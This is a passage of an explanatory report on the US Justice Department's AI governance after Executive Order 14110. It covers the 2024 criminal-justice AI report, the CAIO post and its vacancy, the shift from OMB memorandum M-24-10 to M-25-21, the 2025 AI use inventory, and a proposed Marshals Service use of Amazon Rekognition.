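On 3 December 2024, two days after that deadline, the department completed *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, a 77-page report for President Biden on AI in policing, courts and prisons. Executive Order 14110 had assigned the report to the attorney general. The department had sent Biden a shorter version on 29 October. According to the foreword, the department submitted the report in consultation with the Department of Homeland Security and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The foreword does not mention Mayer or credit any individual author.

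The department drew on six roundtables that Monaco held during 2024 with police, civil society groups, companies and researchers. It also used four meetings on AI and civil rights that the Civil Rights Division held with federal, state and local agencies, and public comments it had requested. In the introduction, the department says that most AI in criminal justice is still conventional statistics, such as regression models, though newer kinds are spreading.

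The report makes recommendations in four areas. The Council on Criminal Justice sets them out in *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), a summary prepared with help from the AI model Claude.

The part on identification and surveillance deals mainly with facial recognition and licence plate readers. The concerns include accuracy that varies across demographic groups and the loss of privacy, as plate readers collect billions of records a year. The department recommends compulsory training for everyone who uses these systems, clear rules on permitted uses, checks on the results, regular audits and public reporting.

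**Forensic analysis.** AI already helps laboratories compare fingerprints and interpret DNA mixed from several people. It can make results more consistent and quantify the chance of error. The department advises laboratories to buy only well-validated tools and to avoid restrictive licences. Human experts should still interpret the results. Current forensic models are generally simple enough for an expert to explain how they reached a result, but more complex ones could cause problems when that expert testifies in court.

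Some predictive policing models forecast where crime will happen, while others try to predict who will commit it or become a victim. By the end of the 2010s, many police forces had dropped models that make predictions about people because of doubts about effectiveness, bias and civil rights. Both kinds rely on past crime data, which miss many offences, such as domestic violence, and reflect where police chose to look. If a model sends more officers to the same places, they may record more crime there, which would seem to confirm the forecast. The department recommends involving residents in setting goals, preferring models that people can interpret, commissioning independent audits and combining forecasts with help from services other than the police.

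**Risk assessment.** Courts and prisons use scores to estimate risks such as a defendant missing a court date or a prisoner reoffending. These scores may be more accurate than unaided judgement, but a tool can look fair by one measure and biased by another. The department wants agencies to record their aims before adopting a tool, introduce it in stages with independent evaluation, tell people about its use, and give them a way to challenge it. A person should make the final decision, with more information than a label such as "high risk".

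The general recommendations resemble M-24-10's minimum practices, but they also address state and local agencies, which the memorandum did not bind. They include asking whether AI is the best solution, keeping an inventory, and testing systems in operational conditions before full deployment. When the department gave this advice, many of its own tools were already in use, and it did not plan to finish testing them until 2025.

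## Mayer's departure and the office since 2025

Mayer left the department in early 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, which gives no exact date. Mayer's Princeton University faculty page, *Jonathan Mayer*, lists the post under previous public service. The department does not appear to have announced the departure, and Mayer does not appear to have published an account of the job.

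The timing of Mayer's departure fits the original plan, which was to serve for 12 months and then return to Princeton. The 12-month commitment ended within days of President Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. There is no evidence that Mayer was dismissed or left in protest. Mayer was an assistant professor when the job began, according to Princeton University, and is now an associate professor of computer science and public affairs there.

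One source suggests that Mayer stayed much longer. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) compares the members of the Chief AI Officers Council, where agencies' AI officers meet, under Presidents Biden and Trump. A footnote includes Mayer among nine Trump-era members. The membership list comes from Leadership Connect, a directory of officials, and his entry is probably out of date. The council's *Leadership & Members* page lists the Justice Department as a member but does not name any agency's officer, so it cannot confirm whether Mayer remained.

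### The new rules

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day of the inauguration. OMB had also based M-24-10 on two statutes, so the memorandum stayed in force until 3 April 2025, when OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The AI strategy that M-24-10 required had been due on 28 March, but the department's latest public strategy was still the one from 2020.

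M-25-21 kept both the CAIO and the governance board. Agencies had until 2 June 2025 to retain or name a CAIO and until 2 July to convene a board, with the same chair and vice-chair as under M-24-10. They must tell OMB within 30 days if the CAIO changes or the post becomes vacant, but they do not have to tell the public.

M-25-21 changed the safeguards more. It merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, *high-impact AI*, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights, safety, access to important services, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

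| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| When OMB presumes that a listed use is covered | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who can decide that a listed use is not covered | The CAIO | An appropriate official, who must notify the CAIO in writing; the CAIO can reverse the decision |
| Safeguards | Nine for all covered uses, six more for rights-impacting ones | Seven for all high-impact uses |
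| Waivers | The CAIO, who must report them to OMB | The same, on the same grounds |
| Extra time | Extensions from OMB of up to a year | No extensions |
| Pilots | Narrow exceptions for trials and testing | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the CAIO |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The first row matters most for police tools. OMB's law enforcement list is largely unchanged, but a component can now argue from the start that a face match is only one lead among several and so falls outside the presumption that listed uses are high-impact. Under OMB's rules, a use can still count as high-impact even if a person reviews the output.

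The seven safeguards are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a chance to seek human review and appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The impact assessment now includes an independent review, which must be done by someone inside the agency.

An official then signs to accept the risk. Vought told agencies to place this decision at the "lowest appropriate level" and encouraged them to give it to whoever is accountable for the results of the work the AI supports. That person may understand the tool best, but also has the most to gain from keeping it. Under the Justice Department's 2024 plan, the CAIO would have decided whether a use met the minimum practices. M-25-21 makes the CAIO responsible for setting up the process and overseeing compliance, which is a weaker position unless the department keeps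 the old arrangement.

Agencies are no longer separately required to check, before using a system, whether it performs significantly worse for some demographic groups. They must still plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination and watch for violations of civil rights law, but an agency could approve a facial recognition tool without measuring its errors by group. Agencies are also no longer separately required to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them. This weakens the right to appeal, because people are unlikely to challenge the use of a tool if they don't know it was used.

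M-25-21 also gave every agency a new one-year period to comply. The Justice Department's new deadline fell four months after the longest possible extension would have ended, and the department did not have to justify the delay for each system.

Denford and colleagues describe the change as a move from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance". The text of the two memoranda supports this. The researchers' comparison of the two councils' members is weaker evidence, since Mayer is one of only nine names on the Trump-era list.

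### Who holds the post now

The department declined to name its CAIO in mid-2025. GovCIO Media & Research still listed the officer as "Unknown" in its 19 October 2026 update. The list had the same entry for Energy, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development.

Someone probably served as CAIO for at least part of 2025 after Mayer left, perhaps in an acting capacity or alongside another role, though that person's identity is unknown. According to the Department of Justice's *Fiscal Year 2025 Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026), the department's data and information offices worked closely with the CAIO during 2025 on carrying out M-25-21 and compiling the inventory. Some of this wording may be left over from the previous year's report, which had nearly the same sentence. But M-25-21 dates from April 2025, after Mayer had left.

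The department then advertised the post in *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer/Chief Science and Technology Advisor*, a vacancy notice that opened on 21 May 2026. The post was a permanent senior executive position with a salary of $151,661 to $228,000. The department first set a closing date of 5 June and later extended it to 10 June. The notice does not mention a current or acting officer. It suggests that the department had no permanent CAIO by then, but an acting one could have remained in place. The department does not appear to have publicly announced an appointment since.

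The advertised job combines Mayer's two titles and is again in the Office of Legal Policy. The new officer would report to the assistant attorney general who runs that office, "or as otherwise delegated", whereas the CAIO reported directly to the deputy attorney general under the 2024 plan. A CAIO who wants to stop a tool used by the FBI or the Marshals would have one more superior to persuade. The job still requires a high level of technical expertise, including knowing how to evaluate AI models, assess bias and design human review. Applicants must also have led technology projects in fields such as investigation, prosecution or national security.

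The FBI, by contrast, has a publicly known AI chief, Katie Noyes, who holds the bureau's own CAIO post and not the department's.

It is even less clear what happened to the Emerging Technology Board. The last public record of its work seems to be of its part in the 2024 inventory, on a page that DOJ updated on 21 January 2025. M-25-21 allowed agencies to use an existing body as their governance board, so the department could have kept it. Neither the 2026 vacancy notice nor the data officer's report mentions the board. The report describes a separate Data Governance Board, which oversees data and has a staff group on AI.

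Readers could also confuse the CAIO's role with the AI task force that the department set up in November 2026. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement that involves AI. The task force deals with other people's misuse of AI, while the CAIO oversees the department's own use.

### Unfinished policies

In April 2026 the Department of Justice listed four pieces of AI work that its data and information offices still had to complete with the CAIO:

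- an interim AI policy
- an AI strategy and compliance plan
- an AI governance rubric
- an AI literacy campaign

The strategy and compliance plan were the most clearly overdue, since M-25-21 required agencies to publish both by 30 September 2025. A table kept by the software reseller Carahsoft lists documents published on that date by State, Treasury, Interior, Agriculture and Commerce, but only the December 2020 strategy for Justice. The table could be incomplete, but according to the department's own report, the work was still unfinished more than six months after the deadline. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 began the day after the deadline, so it cannot explain the missed date.

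M-25-21 also required agencies to update their internal policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy by 29 December 2025, and to write a policy on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department's data board had only begun updating its policies during 2025. The interim AI policy may be meant to fill part of this gap. In 2024 the Department of Justice said it was preparing a final facial recognition policy to replace the interim one, but the April list does not mention that policy either.

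None of the four items appears to have become public since. The department's main page on its use of AI links only to the inventory. The strategy and compliance plan had to be public, but the interim policy, the rubric and the literacy campaign could exist inside the department, because OMB did not require agencies to publish such things.

The Department of Justice now calls that page *Super Intelligence*. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Goudsward, 2026) reports that on 6 October acting Deputy Attorney General Trent McCotter told the department's staff to make the change in official documents and, where appropriate, in court filings. Some agencies have renamed the CAIO post "chief SI officer".

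### The 2025 inventory

The department published its next inventory of AI uses in January 2026, with 315 entries, 31% more than the year before. Weslan Hansen of MeriTalk reports that 188 of these uses were active and that about 62% of deployed uses supported law enforcement. Most of the tools still in development or on trial were for administration and IT.

The department classified 114 uses as high-impact, 10 fewer than it put in the two older categories in 2024. The share of uses in these categories fell from just over half of all entries to 36%. The narrower presumption in M-25-21 may explain some of the fall, but so could retired tools, merged entries or a settled view on litigation software. The department has not publicly reconciled the two lists.

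High-impact uses increased in the rest of the government. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a government-wide total of 445, up from 351 in the older categories. The Justice Department's share fell from more than a third to about a quarter. OMB's combined list has 314 Justice entries, one fewer than the department's own list, and the gap was the same in 2024.

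The Civil Division's entries rose from one to 17, seven of them high-impact. They include tools to help reduce a backlog of immigration cases and to detect fraud in compensation claims. The Bureau of Prisons uses a statistical model to predict misconduct by new inmates and assign them to security levels. It uses other tools to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives analyses airline travel data for "atypical" routes and passenger movements.

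Critics told FedScoop that such predictions can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union said that flagging unusual behaviour as suspicious encourages conformity. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that not even AI can foresee what a person will do. That alone does not make a risk estimate useless, since officials have to make some forecast when they choose a security level. His stronger argument was that a model can learn to discriminate through related variables even when its designers tell it not to. Detecting this requires comparing results between groups, which M-25-21 no longer requires separately.

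Hoffman-Andrews also asked whether defence lawyers would have tools as good as the government's for searching large volumes of evidence. The safeguards do not address this, because they concern whether a tool works and whom it affects. Even a tool that works perfectly could widen the gap between the government and the defence.

The FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50. Nine were high-impact, and Hansen found that none of these had a completed impact assessment. Work on monitoring and fail-safes was still in progress. Other components with high-impact AI reported much the same. This did not yet break the rules, because agencies could keep running such systems until 3 April 2026, as Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* explains. After that date, the department had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply, unless the CAIO had waived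 the missing safeguards. The department has not published which tools met the deadline, and the governance rubric was still on its to-do list that month.

The list also goes out of date quickly. FedScoop reported in August 2026 that Noyes said the FBI had 139 approved uses. The bureau may have approved many of them after compiling its return, some may not be running yet, and the public list leaves out national security systems, so the gap between 139 and 50 does not prove that the bureau hid anything.

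### Amazon Rekognition at the Marshals Service

The 2025 inventory includes a proposal by the Marshals Service to use Amazon Rekognition, the image analysis product listed under the FBI in 2023. According to FedScoop, Rekognition would index the faces in Capture, the Marshals' prisoner database, and compare each new prisoner's face with them. A possible match would alert staff that the prisoner may already have a record. The Marshals expected faster intake, better data and fewer people with two federal identification numbers.

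The department marked the use as high-impact and in "pre-deployment", which covers both development and purchase, and left every risk-management field blank. The blanks are not a violation at this stage, because the testing and the impact assessment only have to be finished before the tool goes into use. But outsiders can't tell from the entry what the Marshals planned to test or when.

The main risk is that the software wrongly matches two people and staff accept the result, which could put one prisoner's history in another's file. A missed match would only leave a duplicate, which is the problem the Marshals already have. The Marshals could test for both errors much as they could test Clearview, using prisoners whose fingerprints confirm their identity. The impact assessment would then have to compare the expected gain with the existing intake process.

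The department's usual safeguard for facial recognition does not suit Rekognition well. For Clearview AI, the department says in the same inventory that a match is "never grounds for law enforcement actions" and that investigators must corroborate it by other means. Rekognition would be used on people already in custody, and the result would go into an official record. An equivalent safeguard would require staff to confirm a match, for instance with fingerprints, before merging two files, but the Rekognition entry does not mention one.

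The Marshals could first try the tool as a pilot, which would be exempt from the minimum practices. The CAIO would have to certify the pilot, and prisoners could opt out "when possible", which may rarely be the case during intake. It is also unclear whether Amazon would allow this use. Amazon later extended its moratorium on police use indefinitely, but the moratorium applies to criminal investigations, and checking for duplicate prisoner records may not count as one. Amazon did not comment on that question to FedScoop, and the department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.
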